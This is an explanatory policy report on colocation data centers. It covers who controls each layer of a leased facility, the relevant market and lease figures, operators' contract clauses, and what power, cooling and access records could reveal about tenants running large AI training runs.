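# What colocation operators know about the workloads their tenants run

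## What is colocation, and who controls what inside a leased rack?

In colocation, customers rent space in a data center for their own computers. The colocation operator provides the space, electricity, cooling and physical security. The tenant installs its servers in racks (also called cabinets) and runs them itself. Smaller companies in particular choose colocation because building a data center is expensive. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, estimates that a typical new 20-megawatt (MW) data center costs $100 million to $200 million, excluding servers.

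AI has made colocation a policy question. Developers train large models on thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. That many chips need a data center, so Pilz and Heim suggested that data centers might be a good place to monitor who is building advanced AI. If the developer owns the building, a monitor has only one company to ask. In a colocation building, the landlord, the servers' owner and their user can be three different companies. How these companies divide control affects how much the landlord knows about the other two, and whether someone could hide a large AI project by spreading it across many landlords.

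In a training run, accelerators produce a model by processing a body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications, that it takes. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

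### Three layers, four arrangements

A working data center has three layers. The facility is the building, with its power supply, cooling, backup generators and guards. The hardware is the servers, the accelerators and the switches that link them. The software runs on the hardware and ranges from the operating system up to the jobs and the data. Pilz and Heim use nearly the same scheme, but they call their top layer "digital resources", meaning the computing that the hardware delivers. They sort data centers into four arrangements according to who holds each layer.

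| Arrangement | Facility | Hardware | Software and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own data center | The company | The company | The company |
| Classic colocation | Colocation operator | Tenant | Tenant |
| Cloud in its own building | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud customer, on machines the provider manages |
| Cloud in colocation space | Colocation operator | Cloud provider, as tenant | Cloud customer, on machines the provider manages |

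A cloud provider owns servers and rents out computing on them over the internet. Where it rents out virtual machines, it shares the top layer with its customer: the provider runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server among several users, and the customer runs everything from the operating system up. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, draw the contrast with colocation at exactly this point. A colocation operator looks after power and networking and leaves the tenant in full control of its software. It has no hypervisor under the tenant's jobs and no account on the tenant's machines, so it has no routine way to list what is running. (Most operators also sell pre-installed hardware, according to Pilz and Heim, and an operator presumably knows what it sold.)

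In classic colocation, the company that signs the lease also runs the jobs. When the tenant is a cloud provider, the provider's customers run the jobs, and the colocation operator has no contract with them.

Tenants control the software, but the operator's staff can still physically reach the machines. Liu and colleagues wanted organizations that distrust one another to compute jointly on servers in the same colocation building, and they saw the operator's physical access as the major drawback. A hostile operator could fit unauthorized hardware inside a server and snoop on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. Their remedy, which they left to future work, is a cage that wipes the server's memory or cuts its power when someone breaks in. A cheaper remedy is to pay a guard. An operator could therefore in principle get at a tenant's data, but it would have to do so deliberately,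 because supplying power and cooling does not expose the data.

### From a single cabinet to an empty building

Operators sell the facility layer as retail or wholesale colocation. Retail tenants lease space by the cabinet or by the cage, a locked, fenced area inside a shared hall that holds one tenant's racks. Retail leases run from a few kilowatts (kW) to a few hundred. In wholesale colocation, one tenant leases a whole hall or building, usually measured in megawatts (MW). The boundary between the two is not fixed. The property firm CBRE quotes wholesale rents from 250 kW upward, while Digital Realty, one of the largest operators, splits its leasing figures at 1 MW.

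By Pilz and Heim's arithmetic, an Nvidia server with eight H100s needs up to 10.2 kW, so 1 MW can power roughly 780 H100s and a 100 kW cage fewer than 80. This leaves out cooling and assumes that every server runs at full power. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a megawatt of 2026 hardware provides more computing than a megawatt of H100s.

Wholesale tenants usually pay a monthly rate for each kilowatt of committed power, which is the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Small tenants pay more per kilowatt. In the last quarter of 2025, Digital Realty signed leases of up to 1 MW at an average of about $282 per kW a month, and larger ones at about $181. CBRE found an average asking rate of $196.25 per kW a month for 250 to 500 kW of wholesale space in the main North American markets in the second half of 2025. Retail customers typically pay a fixed monthly charge. Equinix's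 *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing by the largest operator, describes fixed-charge contracts that last one to five years and then renew a year at a time.

Wholesale tenants have traditionally paid for electricity on top of rent, based on the metered power their servers draw. CBRE notes that US operators increasingly add "take or pay" floors, under which a tenant pays for at least 60% to 85% of its allocated power even if its machines sit idle. Some operators also now charge tenants directly for taxes, insurance and common-area maintenance. None of these charges depends on what the servers compute, so an operator can price and bill a lease without knowing the workload.

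The powered shell is at the far end of the range. Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc*, a company profile, describes it as a barren building with a power connection, which a very large cloud company may rent in whole or in large part. The tenant fits out the interior, so it controls even part of the facility layer. Digital Realty puts shells, storage and office space in a separate category, with a rent per square foot and no price per kilowatt. Morningstar reports that the company has moved away from shells toward fuller service.

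The operator also sells services that directly involve the tenant's equipment. A cross connect is a cable that the operator installs between a tenant's equipment and a telecoms carrier or another tenant. Liu and colleagues point to Digital Realty's cross connects as a way to give two customers in the same building a fast private link. Remote hands is physical work that the operator's staff do on a tenant's equipment at the tenant's request, such as replacing a failed part. The contract determines what else the staff may open or inspect.

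### A chain of supply

Meridian Arc is funding a 430 MW campus in Sullivan County, Indiana, with $5.7 billion of high-yield bonds. Fluidstack has leased all of it, according to CBRE. Fluidstack is a GPU cloud, or "neocloud" in the property trade, meaning a provider that mainly rents out AI accelerators. By the conversion above, 430 MW would power roughly 340,000 H100s if all of it went to servers.

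The landlord usually finishes the halls and switches on the power, and the GPU cloud then installs the accelerators, wires them into a cluster and loads the software that manages them. The GPU cloud rents all or part of the cluster to an AI developer, whose engineers log in remotely and start a training run. The landlord has a lease with the GPU cloud, which has a service contract with the developer. Neither agreement needs to put the landlord in touch with the developer, so the landlord may never have heard of the end user. Pilz and Heim observe that cloud users, in turn, usually do not know where the data center is.

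Chains can also be longer than this. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), a market summary for the property firm JLL, describes AI companies that lease capacity from hyperscalers (the handful of giant cloud and internet companies) and GPU clouds that supply capacity to the same hyperscalers. A developer could therefore rent from a hyperscaler that rents from a GPU cloud that rents from a colocation operator.

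Still, operators have some idea of what customers want the space for. Equinix (2026) told investors that AI workloads drove about 60% of its largest deals in the last quarter of 2025, so someone in the sales process was forming a view of what customers planned to do. But "AI" covers both a bank answering customer queries with a trained model and a laboratory training a new one.

In 2023, Pilz and Heim had the impression that most large AI clusters were in buildings their users owned, although an industry expert told them that Microsoft often used colocation when expanding its cloud into new regions. Leasing now looks more important than their impression suggested. JLL attributes 59% of tenant demand in 2026 to hyperscalers, 11% to GPU clouds and 7% to specialist AI companies. CBRE's list of notable Chicago deals for the first half of 2026 includes Microsoft's lease of an entire campus from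 the operator Compass.

### How much of the world's computing sits in leased space

Pilz and Heim estimated that colocation hosts 30% to 50% of all hardware, but called the underlying figures uncertain. Newer figures from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* fall in the middle of that range. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers held 48% of the world's data center capacity, almost 60% of it in buildings they own and the rest in leased ones. The leased part is about 20% of world capacity. Other colocation makes up a further 20%, and companies' own data centers the remaining 32%. Roughly 40% of the world's capacity is therefore in buildings the main occupant doesn't own. The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because Pilz and Heim counted hardware rather than capacity, and some of the leased hyperscale space may be shells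 where the landlord does very little.

*Most corporate IT is off premises* (Dubie, 2026) reports a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, in which third parties hosted 46% of IT workloads and companies' own data centers hosted 44%. The 46% includes colocation, cloud, hosting and software sold as an online service, so it overstates colocation's share. For example, a company that moves its email to Microsoft adds to the 46% without any colocation operator being involved.

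Synergy Research Group collects quarterly data on more than 320 colocation companies. Its *Tier Two Metro Markets are Reshaping the Colocation World* ranks Equinix, Digital Realty, NTT and China Telecom as the worldwide leaders and notes that the business has a strong local and national aspect. Pilz and Heim put Equinix's share of the global market at 11% in 2023 and most other companies' shares at less than 1% each. Nobody seems to have a firm count of sites. Pilz and Heim found one directory that listed about 2,200 colocation facilities and a research firm that counted more than 8,500, both as of March 2023.

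CRN's *Equinix Grows Revenue, Buys Land* reports that Equinix had 268 data centers in 35 countries and more than 10,000 customers. Its largest customer brings in about 2% of its recurring revenue. An operator like this has thousands of small accounts, and a tenant with a few racks of accelerators would be just another one. The landlord of a single-tenant campus, however, almost certainly knows who its tenant is.

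### What a newcomer could rent today

Very little colocation capacity is available in large blocks. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) put vacancy in the eight main North American markets at 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Its market table shows a total of 148 MW available out of 10,903 MW built. Dallas-Fort Worth had 39.6 MW free, Northern Virginia, the largest market, had 10.8 MW, and Hillsboro, Oregon, had 1.1 MW. Chicago had 20 MW, but no contiguous block of 5 MW or more will come free there this year, and CBRE expects the next large blocks in late 2027 at the earliest. JLL, which covers the whole continent, found vacancy of 1%, with customers already committed to 95% of the capacity under construction and most new tenants signing for delivery in 2028. Ordinary companies that need 500 kW to 3 MW are also struggling to find space.

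Vacancy is higher abroad. CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can’t Keep Up with Demand* (2026) gives an average vacancy of 6.7% across the 16 largest markets in the first quarter, with 8.6% in London and 18% in Hong Kong. That average gives Bogotá, with 44 MW, the same weight as Northern Virginia, with 4,182 MW. Weighting the same table by market size gives about 4.3%, or roughly 700 MW of vacant capacity, a third of it in London and Hong Kong.

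The 148 MW in North America could in theory power about 116,000 H100s. But a buyer would have to lease it in pieces from many landlords in eight metropolitan areas, and much of it may suit only older or less densely packed equipment. CBRE estimates that a rack of ordinary servers draws 3 to 10 kW, which air can cool, and a rack of current AI servers draws around 100 kW, which needs liquid cooling. Converting an air-cooled hall can take more than six months.

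Retail space is emptier than wholesale. According to CRN, Equinix customers use between 75% and 81% of its 371,400 cabinets, depending on the region, which leaves at least 70,000 free. But Equinix warns investors that an older building can run out of power while it still has cabinets available to lease.

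## What do colocation contracts let the operator see and do?

Retail tenants usually sign several documents. The master agreement sets the general terms, and an order lists the cabinets or cage, the committed power and any cross connects. An acceptable use policy lists what tenants may not do, and house rules cover visitors, deliveries and cabling. The operator knows who signed, how much power they reserved and for how long. In the public documents from Equinix, Centersquare, Switch, Markley and Hurricane Electric, the operator never asks what the tenant's servers will compute.

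Many retail contracts are licences rather than leases. A lease generally gives the tenant exclusive possession of a space, while a licence only gives permission to use it and leaves the operator in control of the space. Wholesale tenants more often negotiate a true lease, and few of the terms they negotiate become public.

### What Equinix promises not to do

Transport for London signed Equinix's global terms, dated October 2020, and released its copy under freedom of information law. In the terms, Equinix (2020) promises to guard the building with staff and cameras at the entrances and in the halls, and with card or biometric readers on the doors of private cages. Equinix "does not manage nor monitor" the tenant's servers and does not monitor cross connects. The terms make the tenant solely responsible for monitoring its own equipment and network traffic.

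Equinix and TfL also agreed that supplying space and power gives Equinix no access to anything the tenant stores, processes or transmits. Under the same clause, Equinix therefore does not count as a "data controller" or a "data processor", the two roles that carry duties under European privacy law. Inspecting tenants' jobs would weaken that position, which gives an operator a legal reason not to do it.

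Under the confidentiality clause, a tenant that places equipment in an Equinix building does not disclose the information on it to Equinix by doing so. This protects Equinix from a claim that it received a tenant's secrets and failed to guard them. It may also work against the tenant, because the duty of confidence covers non-public information that one party discloses to the other, and Equinix's own record of how much power a cage draws does not obviously fit that description. The wording also allows a tenant to argue that the record is "technical information", which the clause does cover.

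Equinix's remote hands service, "Smart Hands", covers visual and physical work but excludes application support and access to data. Equinix's examples of this work include uncrating, labelling and inventorying equipment. A tenant that orders an inventory gives Equinix a list of its hardware, though it can avoid this by sending its own staff. The audit right in the form belongs to the tenant, which may inspect its space and Equinix's operating records once every twelve months.

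A similar licence that Equinix offers to US federal customers requires the tenant to keep an accurate list of the people it allows into its space. The tenant may not sublicense the space without written consent, which Equinix can refuse at its sole discretion. If the tenant's equipment creates a hazard or interferes with the building or other customers, the tenant has an hour to stop the problem, propose a plan or let Equinix step in. After that, Equinix may take reasonable steps itself, including suspending service.

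Under Equinix's *Universal Terms Framework*, customers now accept a common set of terms plus a supplement for data center space, so a new tenant does not sign TfL's form. The company's position on data does not seem to have changed, since its *Privacy Statement* excludes data on equipment that customers own or control in its buildings. Equinix presumably knows more when it runs the equipment itself. Its *IBX Policies*, which lists its product rules, includes one for a service called Managed AI Factory.

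### Four other operators

Centersquare, a US operator based in Texas, reserves wider rights. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2024) lets it enter the tenant's space, access the equipment and take any action it reasonably thinks necessary to enforce the agreement. The tenant's visitors need Centersquare's approval in advance, and it may insist on escorting them. It can also move the equipment to another data center in the same metropolitan area on 60 days' notice.

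Centersquare can also require a tenant to provide records, "system tools output" and access to the tenant's premises, as far as Centersquare and its auditor reasonably need them to check compliance. Output from system tools could include logs of what the servers have been running, which makes this the furthest-reaching clause in any of the five operators' documents. The clause is in the section on taxes, so a tenant could argue that it applies only to tax, but its wording covers compliance with the whole agreement. The tenant would produce the logs itself and could edit them.

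Despite these powers, Centersquare says it does not monitor the content that passes through its network, and both sides acknowledge that Centersquare has no access to what the tenant stores or processes.

Switch's *Acceptable Use Policy* and Markley's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) contain an almost identical paragraph on data, so the two US operators probably worked from the same template. Each company says that it has no digital access to tenants' systems and promises not to seek it without consent. The tenant, in turn, promises not to give the operator access to the tenant's information unless the operator agrees in writing, so the operator can refuse to receive it.

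Switch requires tenants to supply installation documents and to get their power distribution equipment approved before deploying it. Tenants may not resell, rent out or timeshare Switch's network or services, or give anyone outside their own enterprise access to the network, unless Switch grants an exception. Read literally, this would prohibit a GPU cloud from serving its customers over Switch's network, so such tenants presumably have exceptions.

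The most detailed hardware declaration comes from tax law. Tenants at Switch's Keep campus in Georgia that claim the state sales tax exemption on data center equipment must send Switch a report by April 1 each year. The report lists every exempt purchase from the previous calendar year, and tenants must include invoices if Switch reasonably asks for them. A tenant that bought its accelerators under the exemption would give the operator an itemized list of them. It could avoid this by paying the tax, but that would be expensive for a large cluster.

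Markley wants notice before any equipment enters the building, schedules every move in or out, and approves the tenant's contractors beforehand. Hurricane Electric, which also sells internet service, asks for very little. Its *Master Service Agreement* requires the tenant's equipment to be industry-accepted computing or communications equipment suitable for a data center. In refusing liability for overloaded circuits, the company says it "does not keep track of the power requirements of customer equipment". Its remote hands service covers tasks of up to 15 minutes, such as pressing a button or connecting a monitor and reporting what is on the screen.

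The table compares the main clauses. The Equinix column combines TfL's form, the federal licence and Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which also applies to anyone who uses the services through a tenant.

| | Equinix | Centersquare | Switch | Markley | Hurricane Electric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tenant must declare | List of people allowed in | Visitors; records and system output on request | Installation documents; power equipment; tax-exempt purchases in Georgia | Equipment before it arrives; contractors | List of people allowed in |
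| When the operator may step in physically | On request; to end interference the tenant has not dealt with | Whenever reasonably necessary to enforce the agreement | To remove a hazard | To remove a hazard | On request |
| Passing the space or contract to others | Only with consent | Contract transfers need consent, except to affiliates or in a merger or sale | No resale or renting out of services without an exception | No rule in the policy | Contract transfers need consent, except to affiliates or a buyer of the company |
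| What is confidential | Contract terms; customer information; building layout | Contract terms; non-public information either side discloses | Audit reports | Audit reports | Contract terms and orders |
| Sanctions and export law | Tenant and its owners must be clear of US and EU embargoes | General promise to obey the law | General promise to obey the law | General promise to obey the law | Tenant must follow export controls |
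| Grounds for suspension or exclusion | Non-payment; unresolved interference; breach of the use policy | Non-payment; unlawful or harmful use | Any breach of the policy | May bar individuals and remove unauthorized cross connects | Non-payment; illegal use; breach of the use guidelines |

Sanctions and export law give an operator its strongest reason to care who the tenant is. In TfL's form, the tenant promises that no US or EU embargo covers it, its owners or its home country. Equinix can terminate immediately by written notice if it reasonably decides that the promise is false or that the tenant is exposing Equinix to a sanctions violation. The promise does not mention the tenant's own customers.

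Hurricane Electric's clause covers goods and information. It bars the tenant from exporting a regulated item, or making it available "directly or indirectly" to anyone outside the United States, without following export control law. Renting controlled accelerators to a foreign customer over the internet might fall under the clause, but Hurricane Electric would have to know about the rental to enforce it.

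Equinix and Switch also do not declare tenants' shipments of foreign-made servers to customs. In *International Shipments*, a page of delivery rules, Equinix refuses to act as importer of record or to take responsibility for how a customer values or classifies its goods. Switch says it cannot act as importer of record.

### A right to look is not a duty to look

In its acceptable use policy, Equinix says that it has no obligation to monitor the information on its services but reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Most of the operators' powers in the table are also optional. The operator *may* enter, investigate or suspend, but it does not promise anyone that it will, so it does not breach the contract if it never looks.

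An operator also has to suspect something before it would use these powers. Suppose a tenant puts nine eight-GPU H100 servers in a 100 kW cage and trains a model on them for three months. It pays its invoices, stays under its committed power and lets in only the people on its access list. It has breached no clause in the table. Centersquare's entry clause is broad enough that the company could probably find grounds to enter the cage, but it would have no reason to.

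Bans on unlawful use also do little to help operators learn what tenants run. Equinix lists spam, hacking, fraud and pirated software among its examples of forbidden conduct, but not training an AI model. If a law did restrict some training runs, an illegal run would breach the catch-all ban on unlawful activity, but Equinix would not learn of the run from the ban. Operators seem to learn of abuse largely from complaints. Switch, for example, reserves the right to charge tenants an hourly fee for dealing with repeated complaints. Spam and network attacks have victims who complain, but a training run mostly sends traffic among the tenant's own machines, which gives outsiders no reason to complain.

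Even the records that an operator has a commercial reason to keep can be wrong. Los Angeles County's *Five-Year License Agreement* (2026) covers a 4,800-square-foot data hall in El Segundo, with 870 kW of committed power, that the county has used since 2017. The county had 29 cross connects but was paying for only 6, because the landlord had not charged for the 23 added during the previous term. Perhaps the landlord knew about them and chose not to charge, but anyone relying on its invoices would have missed them.

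An operator's right to inspect becomes useful once someone else gives it a reason for suspicion. If a government agency named a tenant, Centersquare could enter the tenant's cage, count the servers and demand records. Hurricane Electric requires its internet customers to cooperate with any investigation into alleged illegal use, and it can suspend those that refuse. Equinix reserves the right to work with legal authorities and third parties, including by telling them which customer it believes is responsible. None of these operators would need new contract terms to use these powers. A visit would show the number and type of machines, but to learn what job was running, the operator would still need the tenant's cooperation or a court order.

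Operators could also start asking about workloads fairly quickly. Equinix, Switch and Markley can change their acceptable use policies by posting a new version online, and Equinix states that an additional requirement in the policy does not count as a conflict with a customer's agreement. Centersquare can post changes to its customer guide that take effect three days later. Operators could therefore require thousands of retail customers to declare large AI training runs without renegotiating their contracts. It would be harder to impose this rule on large wholesale tenants with negotiated leases, and on federal customers, whose terms Equinix can change only through an amendment. Operators would also have to rely on tenants to answer honestly, and would risk losing customers to competitors that didn't ask.

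### Keeping the tenant's name private

Contracts often also restrict what an operator can say about the tenant. Companies can sign a separate non-disclosure agreement before negotiating, and the confidentiality clause in a standard contract provides much the same protection afterwards. Centersquare and its customers may not reveal the terms of their agreement without each other's written consent. Hurricane Electric treats its terms and orders as confidential, although it publishes the blank form on its website.

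Contracts differ on whether the operator may name the tenant. TfL's form requires written consent before either side publicly calls the other a customer or vendor. Equinix's federal licence does not require consent for a plain reference. Centersquare's customers give it the right to use their names and logos in marketing. Switch says that all its customers will appear on its customer page so that tenants can find one another, and that this policy overrides any conflicting agreement. A tenant that didn't want to be named would do better with terms like TfL's, or would have to persuade Switch to make an exception.

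Operators can answer the authorities despite confidentiality clauses. Equinix's and Centersquare's contracts both allow disclosure when the law requires it. Unless the law forbids it, Centersquare must then warn the tenant as soon as reasonably practical so that the tenant can contest the demand. The law firm Pillsbury's guide, *Five Legal Provisions to Negotiate in a Colocation Agreement*, lists notice of law enforcement requests among the points to negotiate. An investigator's request to an operator might therefore alert the tenant, unless a court order kept the request secret.

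The public may not learn who has taken a wholesale lease. Companies listed in the United States must file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they may redact parts. Vantage Data Centers' *Wholesale Datacenter Lease* (2016) has asterisks in its title where a name seems to have been, and a note that the missing material went to the SEC separately with a request for confidential treatment.

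Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease* (2025) names CoreWeave, a GPU cloud provider, as the tenant of a whole building. The developer redacted other passages, saying that they are not material and that it treats such information as private. Applied Digital (2025) leased CoreWeave another building that August and filed a redacted copy of that lease too. A landlord with no reporting duties need not publish even the tenant's name.

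Tenants of this size can also place restrictions on the landlord. The CoreWeave lease defines an "Acceptable Counterparty" as a person or company that meets several conditions, including not being a competitor of the tenant. The definition presumably limits who can buy the building or take over the landlord's role. It suggests that CoreWeave worried about what a landlord could learn or do, even without logging in to a server.

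Some wholesale landlords have little reason to enter the halls because their staff have no routine work near the servers. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations*, another law firm's guide, describes leases in which the landlord maintains the structure, building systems and common areas, while the tenant maintains its own premises with its own staff or a contractor it uses at several sites. By contrast, an operator in a shared retail building runs the hall and handles the cabling between cages.

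Operators are sometimes tenants themselves. Under its *Turn Key Datacenter Lease* (2009), Equinix rented space at 350 East Cermak Road from Digital Lakeside. If Equinix sublets such space by the cage, it becomes another party between the landlord and the end user.

A customer can also contract with a reseller instead of the operator. Under Verizon's *Equinix Colocation Resale* (2024), the customer signs with Verizon, a telecoms company, and puts its equipment in an Equinix building.

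Colocation contracts are usually confidential, but some public tenants' terms have been disclosed. Los Angeles County's board papers give the address, the committed power, the rent per kilowatt and the purpose of the hall. Transport for London's contract became public through a freedom of information request. Equinix tries to limit such disclosures by having federal customers acknowledge in their licence that its confidential information includes material exempt from release under the US Freedom of Information Act. Outsiders therefore know about retail contracts mainly from standard forms and a few public tenants, and AI companies may well negotiate different terms.

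### How dense AI hardware is changing contracts

A tenant can't quietly swap ordinary racks for AI racks, which need ten or more times the power, because it would exceed its power limit. Verizon calls this limit the "Draw Cap". A customer that exceeds it has 72 hours to get back under, after which Verizon can charge double for the excess or suspend the customer's power until it complies.

Other operators are slower or more lenient. Centersquare charges one and a half times the normal rate for excess power until the end of the service term. Hurricane Electric warns a tenant that uses more than 80% of a circuit's rating, then adds a fee after 30 days. Switch can make a tenant move to a part of the building with more power. These terms are older than the current generation of AI racks and apply to any equipment, but a tenant that wants to comply has to ask for more power before it installs dense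 hardware.

Some contracts also require tenants to get the operator's approval for alterations or equipment. Centersquare's customers need written consent for any material alteration to their space, which would almost certainly include running coolant pipes into a cage. Switch approves power distribution equipment in advance and has tenants test their machines on ordinary building power before connecting them to the backed-up supply.

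Lawyers now advise operators and tenants to settle power and density terms at the start. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* lists the terms that dense GPU equipment makes more important, including the exact power allocation, charges for exceeding it, any derating (cutting the usable capacity below its nominal level) and any limits on raising density later. The firm adds that the right service guarantees depend partly on the customer's business model and the servers it plans to use. An operator that negotiates these terms learns roughly what hardware is coming, and perhaps what kind of business it will serve, before the first delivery.

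Expensive hardware also raises questions about bankruptcy and credit. Morgan Lewis warns that if one party goes bankrupt, the other may have trouble recovering equipment or may face competing claims on it. It suggests lien waivers, in which the landlord gives up any claim on the tenant's equipment, and bailment language, which makes clear that the landlord is only holding goods that belong to someone else. Operators run credit checks and may ask for financial reports, deposits or prepayment. To settle these terms, an operator may have to find out who owns the accelerators and who is paying for them, which standard retail forms don't cover.

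Pillsbury thinks a high-density AI deployment probably justifies heavily customizing the contract, while a small, unimportant deployment may not. If operators and tenants follow that advice, a large AI tenant will negotiate its contract at length, while a company that takes a few ordinary racks will sign the standard form.

It is less clear how many operators have rewritten their standard terms. In *What Happens to Your Colo Contracts When a Tenant Upgrades*, Nautilus claims that most colocation agreements still assume 5 to 10 kW per rack. It recommends that contracts require 60 to 90 days' written notice of material workload changes and written approval before a tenant installs liquid cooling, limit the power for each cabinet, and state who pays if coolant leaks. Nautilus sells cooling systems to operators, so it gains if they see their contracts and buildings as out of date, and it gives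 no examples of contracts with these terms. The advice is still plausible, because a leak in a shared hall could damage other tenants' equipment and the operator would want to know in advance who is liable.

A notice clause of this kind would give the operator several weeks' warning that a tenant was bringing in accelerators. Nautilus wants the notice so that engineers can check power, cooling and floor loads. For these checks, they need to know the racks' heat output and weight. Whether the tenant will use the racks to train a model or to answer customers' queries makes little difference to the cooling.

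## What does the operator learn from power, cooling and physical access?

Contracts rarely require tenants to declare their workloads, but operators learn something about them by metering electricity, checking that racks won't overheat or overload the floor, and logging who comes in. An operator looking for AI training can often tell from these ordinary records that a cage holds AI accelerators and that they are busy. The operator can at most guess whether the accelerators are training a model or answering users' queries, and has very little evidence of whether any training is part of a larger run with hardware elsewhere.

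### How operators sell and measure power

According to a guide by the hosting company HorizonIQ (2019), the most common way to charge for power is a flat monthly fee for each circuit, the separately protected power line that feeds a rack. The tenant pays the same whether it uses 5% or 80% of the circuit's capacity. The guide also describes charging for committed power and for metered power, which operators bill in kilowatt-hours (kWh).

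An operator that charges a flat fee for power has less reason to measure it. In *overages for power usage*, a 2018 thread on NANOG's mailing list for North American network engineers, one participant called the flat fee "pretty standard in the US" and described fitting a metered power strip to avoid overloading the circuit. In the same thread, Pallat (2018) wrote that when a tenant draws too much, some operators charge extra, some ask the tenant to reserve more, and some do nothing because they aren't monitoring. These are engineers' impressions from eight years ago, and dense AI racks have since given operators more reason to meter.

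Equinix measures a lot and publishes the details. Its *Space and Power* (2026) policy gives each deployment two figures, the infrastructure capacity that Equinix sets aside and the most the tenant may use, called the draw cap. Both are in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), a measure of electrical load that is close to kilowatts for modern servers. The cap applies to the deployment's total load at any one time, so a tenant can't get around it by spreading the load across circuits.

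Equinix told a customer on its user forum that it collects power readings every 15 minutes, and temperature and humidity readings every 60 minutes. Equinix's *Power Consumption Report Column Definitions* lists the figures it derives from these readings, which tenants can download for each cage and day: the average load, the highest reading, a 30-day average of the daily peaks and the total kWh. The report also covers single cabinets and circuits, including circuits whose readings don't affect the bill. Equinix's *Power Draw Data* describes a monitoring portal where tenants can compare their current load with the day, week, month and quarter before, so Equinix keeps at least some readings for months.

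Equinix uses the readings to manage capacity. In the portal, a cage's figure turns yellow when its load comes within 10% of the cap and red when it goes over. Equinix contacts tenants whose use consistently exceeds their allocation. None of these alerts depends on the kind of load.

### Two cages with the same reservation

Suppose two tenants each reserve 250 kW. One installs 24 servers with eight H100s each (192 accelerators in all), which together need up to 245 kW. The other fills 35 racks with ordinary servers at 7 kW a rack, also 245 kW in total. At the average asking rate CBRE reports, $196.25 per kW per month, each tenant pays about $49,060 a month, and their invoices are identical if that price includes electricity.

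Now suppose the operator bills electricity separately. The accelerators train a model all month and average 200 kW, while the ordinary servers average 120 kW. Equinix counts a standard month as 730.5 hours, so the AI cage uses 146,100 kWh and the other cage uses 87,660 kWh. Equinix also adjusts for power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use, so tenants pay for their share of cooling. With a PUE of 1.4 and electricity at 10 cents per kWh, the charges come to about $20,450 and $12,270.

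The operator can work out from these bills that one cage averaged 80% of its reservation and the other 48%. A high average suggests heavy computing, but a film studio rendering frames could also average 200 kW. The AI cage could also produce the lower bill if its accelerators trained at 200 kW for half the month and sat idle at 40 kW for the other half, which averages 120 kW.

Readings taken every fifteen minutes (2,922 per circuit in a standard month) would let the operator tell the cages apart in that case. The AI cage's load would stay steadily high for two weeks and then drop suddenly, while the load from ordinary business servers would more likely rise each morning and fall each evening.

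An operator that meters each cabinet also learns rack density. If the AI tenant puts four servers in a rack, it fills six racks at about 41 kW each, well above the 3 to 10 kW that CBRE gives for ordinary racks. The operator might notice even without a meter, because 250 kW is an unusual amount of power to order for six racks. The tenant could avoid this by putting one server in each rack, which would draw about 10 kW and look like a well-filled rack of ordinary servers. It would have to pay for 24 racks instead of six and use longer cables. This doesn't work for the newest systems sold as complete racks, which draw around 100 kW each.

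### What else the operator sees

A tenant can't easily hide an order for liquid cooling, because the operator has to bring coolant to the cage. Equinix's *Cabinets, power and structured cabling* offers liquid cooling for high-density deployments, and ordinary servers don't need it. Temperature readings add little to what the operator learns from the power meter, because nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat.

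What staff can see depends on the cage. Equinix's *Private Cage with kVA-Based Power* offers mesh or solid walls and open or closed cabinets. An engineer walking past a mesh cage with open cabinets could probably recognize accelerator servers. Solid walls would prevent that, but they are a standard option, so choosing them isn't suspicious.

Equinix keeps good records of visitors, who each pass five security checkpoints, according to its *Digital Services, Shared Responsibility Model & Data Protection*. A customer can order a report of who entered a cage and who has access to it, for the price of two hours of staff time per cage, according to Equinix's *Report Center*. But most work on an AI cluster happens over the network, so the people who run the jobs may never visit.

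Remote hands service, in which the operator's own staff handle a tenant's equipment, can reveal more than cameras. A ticket to replace a failed accelerator would normally name the part. A tenant could send its own engineers instead, but that would get expensive if it had cages in many cities.

The table sets out what each signal is worth.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open | Does the operator keep a record? |
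|---|---|---|---|
| Committed power | The most the cage can draw | What hardware uses it | Yes, in the contract |
| Monthly kWh | The average load | When the load ran, and what it was | Yes, if the tenant pays by the kWh |
| Circuit readings | Busy and idle periods, daily rhythm | Which job caused the load | Every 15 minutes at Equinix; never at some operators |
| Power per rack | Whether racks are as dense as AI racks | Other dense computing; accelerators spread thinly | Yes, if the operator meters each rack |
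| Liquid cooling request | Dense hardware is coming | The chip model and its use | Yes, as an order |
| Temperature and humidity | Heat, which follows power | Everything the power readings leave open | Hourly at Equinix |
| Floor loading | Unusually heavy racks | Whether they hold accelerators or, say, disks | Probably only when engineers have to check it |
| Deliveries | Sender, date, number and size of boxes | What is inside plain packaging | Usually, if staff receive them |
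| Cameras and door logs | Who came and when | What they did, and who uses the servers remotely | Yes |
| Remote-hands tickets | Parts that staff handled | What the servers compute | Yes, as billable work |
| Cross-connect orders | The party at the other end, number of links | What the cables carry | Yes |

An operator would learn most by combining these records, but different teams probably keep them. Sales staff handle the reservation, engineers manage the cooling, loading dock staff handle the boxes, and an automatic system records the power readings. None of these jobs requires the other records.

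### From AI hardware to a larger run

An operator can recognize AI hardware from liquid cooling, 100 kW racks, accelerator boxes on the loading dock or repair tickets, and any two of these together leave little doubt. Dense scientific computing is the workload most likely to be mistaken for AI, and it often uses the same accelerators. A tenant with a few older AI servers, its own engineers and solid cage walls might avoid showing any of these signs. Hiding AI hardware is much harder at several megawatts, because the operator has to design the power and cooling around the equipment.

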